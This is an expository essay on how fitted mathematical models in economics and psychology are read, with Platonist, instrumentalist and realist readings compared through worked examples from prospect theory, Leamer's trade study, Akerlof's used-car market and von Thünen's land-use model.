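# Platonist and Empirical Readings of Mathematical Models in the Social and Behavioural Sciences

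## Fitted models and the ways they are read

Economists, psychologists and decision scientists often study behaviour by writing down an equation, choosing its numbers to match what people did, and then describing the result as something they have found. An economist estimates a country's production function, an equation that relates its output to its labour and capital. A psychologist estimates a woman's probability weight, a number for how heavily a given chance of winning counts in her choices. A country has a coastline and a woman has a pulse whether or not anyone describes them. It is less clear that they have production functions and probability weights in the same way, and fitting the equation does not settle whether they do.

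On a Platonist reading, the model's mathematical structure is the real object of study and the data are its imperfect appearance. On an empirical reading, the model is a claim about observations, or a tool for handling them, and someone has to test how widely it applies. Someone can reject the Platonist reading and still believe in hidden causes. Scientific realists, for example, hold that a model's terms can refer to real things, and they want that claim tested. Another alternative to Platonism is instrumentalism, the view that a model should be judged by its performance, with no claim that its parts exist.

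### Models, parameters and fit

A model stands in for some part of the world, which philosophers of science call its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives a wide spread of examples, among them a small wooden car in a wind tunnel, the billiard-ball model of a gas and the Mundell–Fleming model of an open economy. The models that matter here are equations with blanks in them. Take a simple one for household spending:

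spending = a + b × income

The letters a and b are parameters, numbers to be estimated from data. Estimating them is called fitting, and the equation with the estimates filled in is a fitted model. The usual method takes the difference between what each household spent and what the equation gives for it, and picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared differences smallest.

The recipe gives a best-fitting line for any data, even if spending really climbs in steps. If there are only two households, with different incomes, the line will pass exactly through both. This happens because a straight line can be drawn through any two points, so we learn nothing about households from the perfect fit.

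In *Frequentism-as-model*, the statistician Christian Hennig (2020) quotes a colleague, Davies, on whether an estimated parameter such as b has a true value. Davies believes that a sample of water contains a true but unknown amount of copper, but denies that there is a "true but unknown parameter value". For Davies, a model is adequate if typical data generated from it look like the real data, and several quite different models can meet that standard for the same data. A realist could reply that chemists also usually measure copper through a fitted calibration curve, and nobody doubts that the copper is real because of that. But chemists can check the reading by using a different method, or by adding a known amount of copper and measuring again, and a realist about b needs to offer a comparable check.

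An out-of-sample test of a model is stricter than a check of fit. The analyst fits a and b to data from some households and then predicts the spending of others. Cross-validation repeats this, holding back a different portion of the data each time. Hennig accepts it as a more or less direct measure of predictive quality, but cautions that the process may change after the data come in, and that the method assumes the held-back cases are repetitions of the cases used for fitting. A spending equation that does well on held-back households from a boom year has not been tested on households in a recession.

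### Two theories of a gamble

The theory of choice under risk provides a short example, most of which uses only gambles that pay x dollars with probability p and nothing otherwise. A person's certainty equivalent, c, is the sure amount she values as much as the gamble.

Expected utility theory goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. It assigns a utility, u(x), to each amount of money x. If the utility of nothing is set at zero, a gamble that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing is worth p·u(x), and its certainty equivalent is the amount c that satisfies u(c) = p·u(x). The theory accommodates caution by letting the curve u flatten as the money grows, which puts c below the average winnings, p·x.

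Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put forward prospect theory in 1979 to account for choices that violate expected utility. They changed both factors:

value = w(p)·v(x)

Here v measures gains and losses from some reference point, such as the person's present wealth, and w turns the stated probability into a decision weight, which is called probability weighting. The certainty equivalent now satisfies v(c) = w(p)·v(x). If w(p) equals p, the product has the same form as in expected utility.

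Suppose a woman values a 10% chance of $25 at $4 and a 90% chance of $25 at $19. The average winnings are $2.50 and $22.50, so she values the first gamble above its average and the second below. One analyst assumes that value is proportional to money, v(x) = x, and solves for the probability weights, getting 4/25 = 0.16 and 19/25 = 0.76. Another assumes a slightly curved function, v(x) = x^0.88, using the exponent that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992. The weights are then 0.16^0.88, or about 0.20, and 0.76^0.88, or about 0.79. Both models reproduce her two valuations exactly.

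The woman gave only two sums of money, and each analyst got the weights by combining those sums with an assumption about v. The exponent need not be 0.88, since the weights 0.16^k and 0.76^k fit her answers perfectly for any positive exponent k.

Asking her about more one-prize gambles, however many, could not separate the two analysts, because the size of a single prize cancels out with a power curve. For a 10% chance of $100, the straight version implies 0.16 × $100 = $16. Under the bent version, c has to satisfy c^0.88 = 0.16^0.88 × 100^0.88, which also gives $16.

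Expected utility can also match her answers without probability weighting, provided the analyst leaves the shape of u free. If the utility of $25 is set at 1, then u(4) must be 0.10 and u(19) must be 0.90. A curve through those points exists, though it is slightly odd because it is steepest in the middle. No power curve fits both answers, so whether expected utility "fails" here depends on which curves the analyst allowed before seeing them.

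A different kind of gamble does distinguish the versions. One example gives her a 10% chance of $25 and otherwise $10. For two such gains, prospect theory assigns the weight w(0.10) to the larger one and the remaining 1 − w(0.10) to the smaller.

| Version | Curve for money | Weight on 10% | Weight on 90% | Fits her two answers? | Implied value of the new gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory, straight | v(x) = x | 0.16 | 0.76 | Exactly | $12.40 |
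| Prospect theory, bent | v(x) = x^0.88 | 0.20 | 0.79 | Exactly | $12.85 |
| Expected utility | u through the required points, joined by straight lines | 0.10 | 0.90 | Exactly | $11.09 |

Her answer to the new question would be an out-of-sample test. At most one of the three, and possibly none, would predict it to the cent.

### What "her probability weight" might mean

The first analyst's statement that the woman's weight on a 10% chance is 0.16 can be about at least three different things.

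The fitted model can be read as describing an ideal agent, a chooser whom the equation defines completely and whose weight is exactly 0.16 because the modeller made it so. Ideal agents are a legitimate device, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes fully rational agents with frictionless planes. It also reports the philosopher John Norton's distinction between approximation and idealisation. An approximation describes the target itself inexactly, as when someone says that the pendulum on the wall takes roughly two seconds to swing. An idealisation introduces a second system to stand for the target, such as a pendulum with a weightless string. The ideal chooser is an idealisation in this sense. The reading becomes Platonist when the ideal chooser becomes the thing under study and the woman's answers are treated as inexact copies of it. On that reading, if she says $5 next week,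 the error is in her answer.

The sentence can also be read as a claim about her mind, that she has a stable tendency to treat a 10% chance as if it were 16%. That tendency should then turn up in other gambles and on other days. This is a realist claim, and of the readings it runs the greatest risk of being wrong. It also makes the gap between 0.16 and 0.20 a real disagreement, because at most one of the analysts has her weight right, though her two answers are not enough to tell which.

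The modest reading takes 0.16 as a summary of her answers. Philosophers call a model phenomenological if it represents only observable properties and postulates no hidden mechanism. On this reading, 0.16 with a straight curve and 0.20 with a bent one record the same two facts, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings can record the same temperature, and it makes no sense to ask which number is really hers. Someone who reads the number this way may still want to predict with it, but then has to show that the predictions are accurate.

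The algebra is the same in all three cases, so nobody can tell from the equation which reading its user has in mind. The user's aim is a better clue. Hennig cites the statistician Cox, who in 1990 distinguished substantive models, which represent causal mechanisms, from empirical models, which help to estimate relations between variables without trying to explain how those relations come about. (Cox's third class, indirect models, covers tasks such as filling in missing values.) Problems arise when an analyst estimates a weight to describe a relation between variables and then reports it as though it represented a causal mechanism.

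The Platonist reading of a model is a claim about what the model describes, and people can accept or reject it whether or not they think numbers exist. Philosophers of mathematics use "platonism" for a separate doctrine, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Platonism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2009) breaks into three claims: mathematical objects exist, they are abstract, and they are independent of intelligent agents and their language, thought and practices. Abstract here means outside space and time and without causal effects. Someone can accept all three claims, holding that the number 0.16 would exist even if no person ever had, and still deny that anything in the woman corresponds to it. A nominalist, who thinks there are no abstract objects, can believe that she really does distort probabilities and that decimals are a handy way of describing how.

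### Shielding and reifying

Critics of mathematical social science tend to conflate two complaints. One is that modellers shield their models from evidence. The other is that they reify abstractions, for example by treating a fitted curve as a thing that exists in the system being modelled. Modellers can do both in the same piece of work, but they can also do either without the other.

Suppose the woman values the new gamble, the one with $10 as its worse outcome, at $15. All three versions have then missed by more than $2. An analyst who wanted to protect one of them could say that she misread the question, that her tastes had shifted since the morning, or that the theory only covered people who think carefully. Any of these might be true, but the analyst shields the theory by having an excuse ready for every possible answer and checking none of them. Hans Albert, a German philosopher, called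 methods that protect economic models in this way "model platonism". An analyst can protect a model this way without believing that anyone has a 0.16 in her head, and calling the model a mere convenience can even make that easier.

An analyst might claim from the first two answers that 0.16 is a fact about the woman's psychology, predict $12.40 for the new gamble, and give up the claim when she says $15. This analyst did not shield the claim from the evidence. The earlier mistake was to treat a perfect fit as evidence for the weight when other weights fitted just as well.

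Shielding and reification need different remedies. Requiring modellers to state beforehand which answers would count against the model helps against shielding. It does little about reification, because a model's predictions can pass repeated tests even if its parts correspond to nothing. Guarding against reification requires evidence for the parts themselves, like the evidence chemists have for copper.

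### Where the warnings come from

People who worry about reification usually quote one of three sayings, each of which originally had a more specific meaning than it does now.

The oldest is the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's "Fallacy of Misplaced Concreteness". In *Science and the Modern World* (1925), Whitehead was writing about physics and criticised "simple location", the seventeenth-century assumption that one can say where and when a bit of matter is without mentioning any other place or time. He thought this a useful abstraction that scientists had taken for the most concrete fact about nature, and called the error "mistaking the abstract for the concrete". He does not discuss fitted models, but late in the book he turns to political economy in the period after Adam Smith's death in 1790, and suggests that it arguably did more harm than good. It cleared away fallacies and taught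 people how to think about the economic revolution then under way, but it also fixed in their minds a set of abstractions that "de-humanised industry". Whitehead objects to forgetting the limits of abstractions, and in the same passage he calls the method of abstracting "triumphant, provided that the abstractions are judicious".

"The map is not the territory" comes from Alfred Korzybski, a Polish engineer who settled in the United States after the First World War. *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity*, a map scholar's essay on Mapping as Process, transcribes the early versions. In a 1931 lecture, Korzybski imagined a map that wrongly placed Paris between Dresden and Warsaw, which would lead travellers astray. His 1933 book contains the famous sentence, which adds that a correct map has a "similar structure to the territory, which accounts for its usefulness". S. I. Hayakawa's popular account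 of 1939 dropped that second half, and the essay finds that later writers mostly quoted Hayakawa's version under Korzybski's name. The omission matters here because an instrumentalist can accept the short slogan, whereas the full sentence is close to scientific realism. On that reading, the map works because it gets something right about the order of the cities, and a traveller can find out whether it does.

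The statistician George Box supplied the third, "All models are wrong, but some are useful". Rick Wicklin, in SAS's *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025), traces the first half to a 1976 article and the whole sentence to a 1978 talk, published the following year. Box was arguing for simple models and against adding detail in the hope of reaching a correct one. Wicklin makes a point that applies to the woman and her gambles, that a straight line fitting the data well doesn't show that whatever generated the data is equally simple. Hennig objects to the saying because calling every model wrong implies that a model could have been true, and Hennig doubts that the distinction means anything when mathematics and observer-independent reality are different domains. A realist would object instead that a model can be wrong as a whole and right about a part, as a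 bad map may still show Dresden in the correct place.

Box's 1976 article also contains a less famous line that an analyst can apply: the scientist "must be alert to what is importantly wrong". Suppose the woman's curve for money is bent, with an exponent of 0.88, and the analyst has assumed it is straight. The error makes no difference when pricing single-prize gambles at 10% and 90%, but it puts the price of the gamble that pays at least $10 off by 45 cents. If the analyst wanted to know how the woman's mind handles a 10% chance, the answer of 0.16 is wrong.

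## The view that economic theory describes ideal objects

An economist who proves a theorem about a perfectly competitive market makes no claim about any actual market, because the buyers in the theorem are ideal agents. Many theorists are content with this, with good reason, since it can be useful to know what follows from an assumption even if nobody satisfies it. Difficulties arise when someone applies the conclusion to a real market and then finds evidence against it.

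### What theory can do without predicting

Gibbard and Varian (1978), in *Economic Models*, call a model "a story with a specified structure". The structure is a set of postulates, like those of pure geometry, and the story specifies what kinds of thing the symbols stand for, such as firms, prices or consumers. On their account, the statements in the theory of the firm are neither true nor false, because the theory is a story about firms in general. The statements become true or false in what Gibbard and Varian call an applied model, where an economist specifies, for example, that the firm is General Motors and the product is its cars.

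A theorist can therefore study a structure as a geometer studies triangles, and needs evidence only when applying it. For Gibbard and Varian, an economist who applies a model as an approximation supposes that its conclusions are nearly true because its assumptions are nearly true. She decides how accurate the conclusions need to be, then hypothesises that there is some degree of accuracy, δ, for which two things hold: the assumptions are accurate to δ in the case at hand, and wherever they are accurate to δ, the conclusions are accurate enough. On their reading, Milton Friedman asked only for accurate conclusions. Gibbard and Varian want the link between assumptions and conclusions because economists often ask what would happen under conditions nobody has seen yet, and without it they would have no reason to trust the model there.

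Many popular models are not nearly accurate enough for this. In George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market, sellers know whether their cars are good and buyers do not. Suppose half the cars are good and half are bad. A good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner, and a bad car is worth $4,000 to a buyer and $3,000 to its owner. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $7,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so buyers conclude that any car on offer is bad and pay no more than $4,000. The good cars go unsold, although a sale at $9,000 would leave both buyer and seller better off.

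Nobody thinks real dealers and buyers are quite like this, yet most readers feel they have learned something about markets. The economist Robert Sugden explains this feeling by treating such a model as a counterfactual world that the modeller has built. Others would treat it as a simplified picture of our world. We need an inductive inference to get from the model world to the real one, and Sugden thinks we can be more confident in that inference the more credible the model world is as an account of what could have been true. This seems right about how economists come to be persuaded, but a credible model can still be false of the real used-car market.

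Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler have made the most sustained case for economic theory that does not predict. Their *Economic Theories and Their Dueling Interpretations* (2022) compares economic models to an architect's scale model of a town square. The architect might use it to show an existing square, to propose a new one, or to test whether the buildings would fit. The paper calls a model of the last kind analytical. A theorist might use one to find out whether rational agents could show some puzzling behaviour observed in people, without believing that the model explains why people behave that way.

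Theory can also expose bad arguments. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018), in *Economics*, give the example of a government that expects a new $2 tax to raise $2 million because a million units are currently sold. If sales then drop to 800,000, the tax will raise only $1.6 million. An economist can point out that the calculation ignores the drop in sales without knowing how large it will be. They define a theory as predicting an outcome if the outcome follows under every plausible way of modelling the situation, and as providing a critique of an argument if the argument holds under only some of those ways, or none.

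Critique in this sense requires much less than prediction does. One model in which a conclusion doesn't hold is enough to refute the claim that it must follow, and the model need not be true of anything. The model must still count as plausible, though, and the 2018 paper takes the list of plausible models as given. An economist whose list contains only models of people who care about money will reject many arguments that would survive on a longer list, so critique also requires some evidence about people.

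In *Economic Models as Analogies*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2013) describe models as "theoretical cases" that economists can reason from, as they do from experiments and historical data. Their example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If both players care only about money, the proposer should offer next to nothing and the other should accept. Experiments since 1982 have often found otherwise. These results would refute the model if it were a general rule about how people play, but Gilboa and colleagues treat it as a case, and cases "cannot refute other cases". An economist who has to predict a real ultimatum game for millions of dollars would ask whether it resembles the theoretical analysis more than the experiments, and could decide either way.

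### Hans Albert's charge

Fifty years earlier, Hans Albert had argued that economists already protected their models far too well from refutation by evidence. He followed Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory has to rule something out and that scientists should look for what it rules out. Albert's *Model Platonism*, published in German in 1963 and in English translation in 2012, criticises neoclassical economics, the tradition that derives market outcomes from individuals doing the best they can for themselves.

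The law of demand shows how this happens. When the price of a good rises, people buy less of it, other things being equal. The qualification is harmless if the economist can list the other things and check them. For example, if incomes and the price of tea stay the same, the law implies that people will buy less coffee when its price rises. Albert objected to the clause when the other things are left unspecified. If the price of coffee rises by 10% and sales go up by 5%, the economist can attribute the increase to some other change, since something else will always have changed. Albert regarded such a clause as an alibi that covers every possible behaviour, and a law with such an alibi gives no information about what buyers will do.

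Tastes are especially hard to check among the factors that economists hold constant. If the only sign that tastes have changed is that people bought more coffee at the higher price, the economist is using the counterexample as evidence for dismissing it. With independent evidence, such as a survey of coffee drinkers or a news story about coffee's health benefits, the economist's claim that tastes had changed could be tested and found wrong.

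An "other things equal" clause can still be legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* notes that the laws of biology, psychology and economics seem to differ from those of physics, and banning such clauses would leave these fields with few laws. The economist need only state, before seeing the sales figures, which factors would excuse a failed prediction.

Albert also objected that economists modelled markets in an institutional vacuum and relied on unrealistic assumptions about behaviour. *The enduring relevance of the model Platonism critique for economics* (Arnold and Maier-Rigaud, 2012) argues that institutional, behavioural and experimental economists have since taken up these two objections, with varying success. But an economist can still use the same open-ended clause as an alibi for a model full of psychological detail.

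### A theorem that cannot fail

The logic behind the charge is clearest in the work of the economist Max Albert. Max Albert (1996), in *"Unrealistische Annahmen" und empirische Prüfung* ("'Unrealistic assumptions' and empirical testing"), starts from the way economists usually present a model, as a list of assumptions from which they prove a conclusion. Write A for all the assumptions taken together and F for the conclusion. If the proof is correct, then

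A → F

When a model derives a conclusion F from a set of assumptions A, the statement "if A, then F" is a tautology. It is true whatever the world is like, just as it is true that if Bill is a bachelor then Bill is unmarried. Observing that F is false shows only that at least one of the assumptions is false, and the assumptions may be false even if F is true, since a true conclusion can follow from false premises. No data can therefore refute an economist who claims only that A implies F.

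Max Albert's main example is a study of world trade that the economist Edward Leamer published in 1984, and that other economists often held up as a model of how to combine theory with data. The theory explains what countries export by what they have. Suppose that a country has 20% of the world's farmland and accounts for 5% of the world's consumption. If people everywhere have the same tastes, its inhabitants use up the services of 5% of the world's farmland, and the services of the other 15% leave the country in the form of exported goods. Doing this for land, labour, capital and so on all at once gives the equation

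net exports = B⁻¹ × (own endowment − consumption share × world endowment)

where B⁻¹ converts quantities of land, labour and capital into quantities of goods. A country's exports are then a linear function of its endowments.

To get there, Leamer had to assume that labour and capital never cross borders, that goods cross them freely and sell at the same price everywhere, that all countries have the same technology, that every factor of production is fully employed, and that wages and other factor prices are equal around the world. He also made several similar assumptions. Leamer knew that practically all of the economic ones were false. His book documents large price differences between countries, due partly to transport costs and tariffs.

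The equation still fitted surprisingly well. Leamer looked at ten groups of goods across some sixty countries and measured fit by R², the share of the variation between countries that an equation accounts for. In 1958, R² was at least 0.8 for eight of the ten groups, and in 1975 it was above 0.7 for six. Max Albert finds these figures hard to interpret, partly because Leamer had grouped the goods using estimates of the same equation on finer data. But he takes them at face value to ask what anyone could learn from them.

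This question is hard to answer. The theory can't explain the good fit, because it derives the fit from conditions that did not hold. A bad fit would have shown that some assumption was false, but Leamer had already shown that. Leamer called the theory tautological and wrote that judging how well it approximates the data is "ultimately a matter of aesthetics". The study still records trade in two years, and an economist might conjecture that the linear relation also holds in other years. But that would be a new claim, which the theorem does not support as long as the theorem's assumptions are false.

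### Laws and situations

Max Albert's remedy is to stop treating all assumptions alike. Some are law-like, which is to say that they are supposed to hold always and everywhere, such as the assumption that people can rank any two bundles of goods. Others describe a situation, such as who owns what or whether transport is free. Write T for the law-like assumptions, the theory proper, and S for the situation. The model is T and S together, and "if T and S, then F" is still a tautology. But

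S → F

is not. It says that F will occur wherever S does, and this follows from the theory without being true by definition. An economist can go and find a situation of type S, or set one up in a laboratory, and look. If F does not occur, the theory is in trouble.

Economists do not always make clear whether an assumption is a law about how people behave or part of the description of the situations a theory covers. In experiments on games, they usually assume that players are in equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing strategy alone. This assumption can be tested if it is a law about how people play. If it is part of the description of the situation, the theory applies only to games in which people happen to play that way, and loses its empirical content. Many experimenters instead hypothesise that players will reach equilibrium once they have had time to learn, and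 give them that time in the experiment.

This covers the cases in which S is true. Usually S is false, and then S → F gives no information about the case at hand. The standard reply is that a false assumption does no harm if the conclusion is robust, meaning that a realistic version of the model would lead to the same conclusion. This reply adds almost nothing, because some realistic model implies F if F is true and has an explanation, and none does if F is false. Checking whether F is robust therefore amounts to checking whether F is true, which is what Friedman already asked for.

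Max Albert has since proposed a stricter version, in which F is robust if it follows from the theory combined with each description of the situation that is more realistic than S. Nobody can check all these descriptions, so robustness is a conjecture. Critics test it by looking for real features that S leaves out and that would overturn F.

His illustration is a ball that rolls down a slope and reaches the floor. The first model treats the slope as flat. A critic discovers a ridge across the slope that ought to stop the ball, so the first model explained nothing, even though it got the outcome right. Then someone finds a hole at the ridge's lowest point. A model that includes the ridge and the hole again implies that the ball gets through, though it still leaves out the bumps on the slope. The critic may say that the bumps could be high enough to stop the ball, but has to produce evidence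 that they are. Until then, the model counts as an approximate explanation of why the ball reaches the floor, though it may be quite wrong about how long the ball takes.

Leamer's study fails this test. Adding transport costs makes the model more realistic, and the linear relation no longer follows.

A better example is the American market for newly qualified doctors. By the 1940s hospitals were competing so hard for staff that they hired students almost two years before graduation, when nobody knew much about the students' abilities or preferred specialties. In the 1950s a clearinghouse began to match students with hospitals using each side's rankings, and the early hiring stopped. Game theorists attributed this to the stability of the matches. No student and hospital would both prefer each other to the partners they had been given, so there was little to gain from bypassing the clearinghouse.

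The models behind this explanation left out some important facts, such as that students and hospitals can gain by lying about their rankings. The economists John Kagel and Alvin Roth tested this with very small laboratory markets, where lying is more advantageous than in large ones. Their subjects lied, but a stable procedure still significantly reduced early contracts, while an unstable one did not. Couples who wanted jobs in the same city were another complication, because a stable match may not exist when they take part. Simulations using several years of real rankings produced a stable match every time. Both studies seriously tested the conclusion, but neither proves that it is robust.

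Max Albert thinks Akerlof's paper persuades people for the same reason. Akerlof considered obvious remedies, such as warranties, and argued that they would not restore an efficient market. On this account, readers are persuaded because they have seen objections fail, which is a better reason for belief than credibility in Sugden's sense.

### When the laws are false

All of this helps with false descriptions of situations, but the laws of neoclassical economics are also doubtful, since laboratory experiments have repeatedly contradicted its account of how people choose. If T is false, the model cannot explain F even approximately, because an approximate explanation in Max Albert's sense requires true laws. Criticism of the laws is also less productive than criticism of the descriptions. Someone who objects that Leamer left out transport costs has told us what to add, whereas someone who shows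 that people don't maximise utility hasn't told us what they do instead.

Max Albert argues that a false theory can still be worth using, because false premises can have true consequences. People may not always be selfish, but they may be selfish when they trade on a stock exchange. An experiment that refutes the general claim does not refute the claim about stock exchanges, which economists can test separately. The general theory then serves as a heuristic, a source of hypotheses that each need their own evidence. Physicists use Newtonian mechanics even though it is false, but they can use general relativity to work out where it will work. Economists have no comparable successor theory from which to work out where selfishness is a safe assumption.

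Under Max Albert's rule, a heuristic can survive occasional failures, but economists should give it up when failures accumulate or when a better theory explains both its successes and its failures. Albert does not specify how many failures are too many. The rule also works only if someone counts them, because an economist who publishes the stock-exchange result and forgets the failures could keep a false theory in use indefinitely.

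### Chameleons

The finance economist Paul Pfleiderer calls a model a "chameleon" if its status changes when someone challenges it. Suppose a model leaves out bankruptcy costs and government guarantees, and in it banks do best by borrowing nearly all the money they lend. The economists who built it recommend it to regulators as a reason to let banks borrow heavily. When a critic brings up the guarantees, they reply that the model only shows what would follow if there were none. Pfleiderer wants economists to pass models through a "real-world filter" before applying them, and to reject those whose critical assumptions contradict what we already know. Using the filter requires knowing which assumptions are critical, and Max Albert's robustness test provides a way to find out.

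Gilboa and his colleagues come close to describing a chameleon when they remark that an economist who has offered a model as an explanation may, in front of an aggressive audience, "take a step back" and present it as a mere exercise. They report this practice without recommending it. They also describe the reverse, where economists come to claim more for a model than they first did. In 1982 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used a model of a highly simplified economy to show that the best path for consumption over time need not be smooth. That one model was enough to undermine the belief that large swings in consumption must be inefficient. Later economists took the model and its many variants as descriptions of actual economies, a claim that one model is nowhere near enough to support.

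The four theorists, then, avoid model platonism when they use models for critique. The tax example contains a definite claim, that the government's figure doesn't follow, and anyone can check it. The analogies are harder to defend. Gilboa and colleagues write that in the case-based approach "models cannot be wrong", and leave it to the reader to judge how similar a model is to the problem at hand. Aydinonat, in *Economic Models as Argumentative Devices*, objects that anything resembles anything else in some respect, so similarity left this vague can't justify an inference. Economists also have a whole collection of models to choose from, as Dani Rodrik emphasises, which doesn't help. If a prediction fails, the economist can conclude that they picked the wrong model and keep the model unchanged.

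The four could reply that they are describing what economists do, and that a lawyer who argues from a bad precedent hasn't refuted the precedent either. That is fair, but then the judgement of similarity is what needs testing, and economists can test it if they make it early enough. Before the game for millions of dollars begins, an economist can declare that the whiteboard is the closer case and that the proposer will offer less than a tenth of the money. If the offer is 40%, she was wrong about which case was closer, and after a few dozen such games we would know how far to trust her analogies.

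## The view that models capture real mechanisms and dispositions

An economist could have a good record with her analogies and still not know why some of them work. Scientific realists think the reason is often that something operating in the model also operates in the world. In *Realistic realism about unrealistic models*, the philosopher of economics Mäki reduces this view to three claims: the world has a structure that scientists did not create, their models are true or false because of that structure, and good scientists try to describe it correctly. He leaves out stronger claims that other realists often add, such as that most current theories are roughly true, so economists have to find out case by case whether they have described a real cause.

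Unlike a Platonist, a realist who uses a model of perfect agents is making a claim about actual farmers or buyers, and that claim may be false if the data conflict with the model. Mäki draws a similar distinction between two ways economists treat their models. They use a model as a "surrogate system" if they study it to learn about something else, and as a "substitute system" if they study it for its own sake and no longer ask whether it resembles anything.

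### Isolating one cause

Mäki's favourite example is a model of farming that J. H. von Thünen published in the 1820s. It has a single town on a flat plain, equally fertile everywhere, with no rivers and no outside trade, and its farmers use their land in whatever way pays best. Suppose that a hectare of dairy land earns $500 a year before transport, and that taking its milk to town costs $20 for each kilometre. A hectare of grain earns $200 and costs $5 a kilometre. At a distance of d kilometres, the farmer is left with

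dairy: 500 − 20d

grain: 200 − 5d

Dairy and grain pay equally well at 20 kilometres. Dairy pays better closer in, and grain pays better further out, until grain earns nothing at 40 kilometres. The plain therefore has a disc of dairy farms with a ring of grain around it.

Nobody has found such neat rings around a real town. Mäki argues that the model can still be true about the effect of transport costs on land use. Its false assumptions exclude other influences, as a vacuum pump does in an experiment on falling bodies. Mäki calls this isolation. If distance affects farmers around a real town as it does those on the model's plain, the model describes a real mechanism, even if it predicts the wrong pattern of land use everywhere.

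This is more lenient than Max Albert's robustness test, under which the conclusion must still hold when someone adds the missing facts. If a navigable river crosses the plain, farmers along its banks can ship milk cheaply from much further away. The rings disappear, so the conclusion fails, but the claim about transport costs still holds and explains why the dairy zone now stretches along the river.

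The danger of such leniency is that anyone can defend a failed model by saying that it isolated a real mechanism which other causes outweighed. The claim about the mechanism therefore needs testable consequences of its own. For example, if a new road cuts the cost of carrying milk to $15 a kilometre, the edge of the dairy zone should move out from 20 to 30 kilometres, other things being equal. If a real town gets such a road, prices and rents stay much the same, and nobody beyond the old edge has switched to milk ten years later, then transport costs do not work there as the model implies.

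Mäki also explains how an economist can turn some false assumptions into claims worth testing. For example, an economist who assumes that a country has no foreign trade may mean that its trade is too small to matter for her purpose. To check this, she decides how accurate her answer has to be, works out how large an effect she can ignore, and then estimates the actual effect. If it is too large, she has to add trade to the model or apply the model only to countries that trade very little. Mäki does not accept a restatement such as "This assumption makes the mathematics manageable", because a realist wants a claim about the economy and this one, though it may well be true, is about economists.

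Mäki, in *Contested Modeling*, applies this to the financial models that critics blamed after the 2008 crisis. Those models assumed that everyone had the same complete information, and asset bubbles could not occur in them. The economist Joseph Stiglitz wrote that theorists had hoped a world with slightly imperfect information would be much like a world with perfect information. He thought they were wrong, and that their models left out the factors that produced the crisis. But he also pointed out that economists have no rigorous way to measure how imperfect information is. The claim that the imperfections are negligible can therefore be false, as realists require, but economists can't yet properly check either that claim or Stiglitz's view that the imperfections are not negligible.

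The weakest step in the account is the assumption that a cause works the same way alone as it does alongside other causes. Gravity fits this assumption, because astronomers can calculate the sun's pull on a planet and then add Jupiter's. Mäki accepts that other causes may not be separable in this way. A biologist who leaves the heart out of a theory of the human body has not isolated the rest of the body, and an economist who leaves institutions out of a model of a developing country may be making the same mistake. The farmers in von Thünen's model respond to transport costs because they are free to choose their crops, and a new road may not change what they grow if officials choose for them.

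### Preferences and electrons

Preferences cannot be observed directly, and economists have long disagreed about whether they are anything more than choices. Behaviourists think that ascribing a preference just redescribes a pattern of choice, while mentalists think that a preference is a real mental state that helps to cause the choice. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the mentalist view and compare preferences and beliefs with electrons. Physicists do not observe electrons directly either, but they see the trails that electrons leave in a cloud chamber, and few people doubt that electrons exist.

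Their main opponents are the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who made a case for "mindless economics" in 2008. Gul and Pesendorfer hold that only choices count as evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. Dietrich and List reply to the first claim that sciences keep finding new kinds of evidence, as biologists did with better microscopes. They see no principled reason for economists to ignore what people say or how their bodies react. They reply to the second claim that a theory can be about more than the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up broken pots, for example, but their theories are about how people lived. An economist could therefore test her theories on choices alone and still be a mentalist.

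In an example from Amartya Sen, a dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one, but takes the small one if the large apple has gone. No ranking of the apples yields both choices, since the guest picks medium over small on one occasion and small over medium on the other. The guest may be following a rule against taking the biggest apple, or may want the host's approval. Dietrich and List think there is a fact about which explanation is right, even if both fit every choice so far. An economist could ask the guest, or look for a new situation in which the two explanations predict different choices. For example, a guest who only wants approval might take the large apple when the host is out of the room.

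Dietrich and List's positive argument starts from a theory's "ontological commitments", the things that must exist for the theory to be true. The theory of particle physics, for example, is committed to electrons. They say that the best theories of economic choice are committed in the same way to something that plays the role of preferences or beliefs. In a normal science, they argue, people provisionally accept the commitments of their best theories as real, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theories. They conclude that, because economics is a normal science, economists should provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs are real.

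They define a mental state, roughly, by the role it plays in an agent. Beliefs represent the world, and preferences move the agent to act. They do not expect to find a utility function in the brain. We explain why a cat went to the kitchen by its desire to eat and its belief that there is food there. If the smell of food starts coming from the living room, we can predict that the cat will go there next, which nobody could do by tracing its neurons.

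Dietrich and List also do not treat every feature of the mathematics as a feature of the person. If an economist doubles all of someone's utilities in expected utility theory and adds three, the theory's predictions stay the same. Most economists would therefore consider it meaningless to say that she gets twice as much utility from one outcome as from another, whereas a Platonist might wonder which scale is the true one.

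### When there are several best theories

The argument depends on there being a best theory, or a group of best theories with the same commitments. Physicists who accept electrons have no successful rival theory that does without them. The theory of choice, by contrast, has candidates besides expected utility and prospect theory. Psychologists in the tradition of Herbert Simon and Gerd Gigerenzer model people as following simple rules, such as taking the first option that is good enough, and Moscati (2021) objects in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory* that these models contain no preferences.

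Dietrich and List themselves mention Simon and Gigerenzer to show that economists should not insist on maximisation, and say that only research can settle which theory explains behaviour best. But until it does, the inference from "our best theory needs it" to "it is real" can support the reality only of what the rival theories share.

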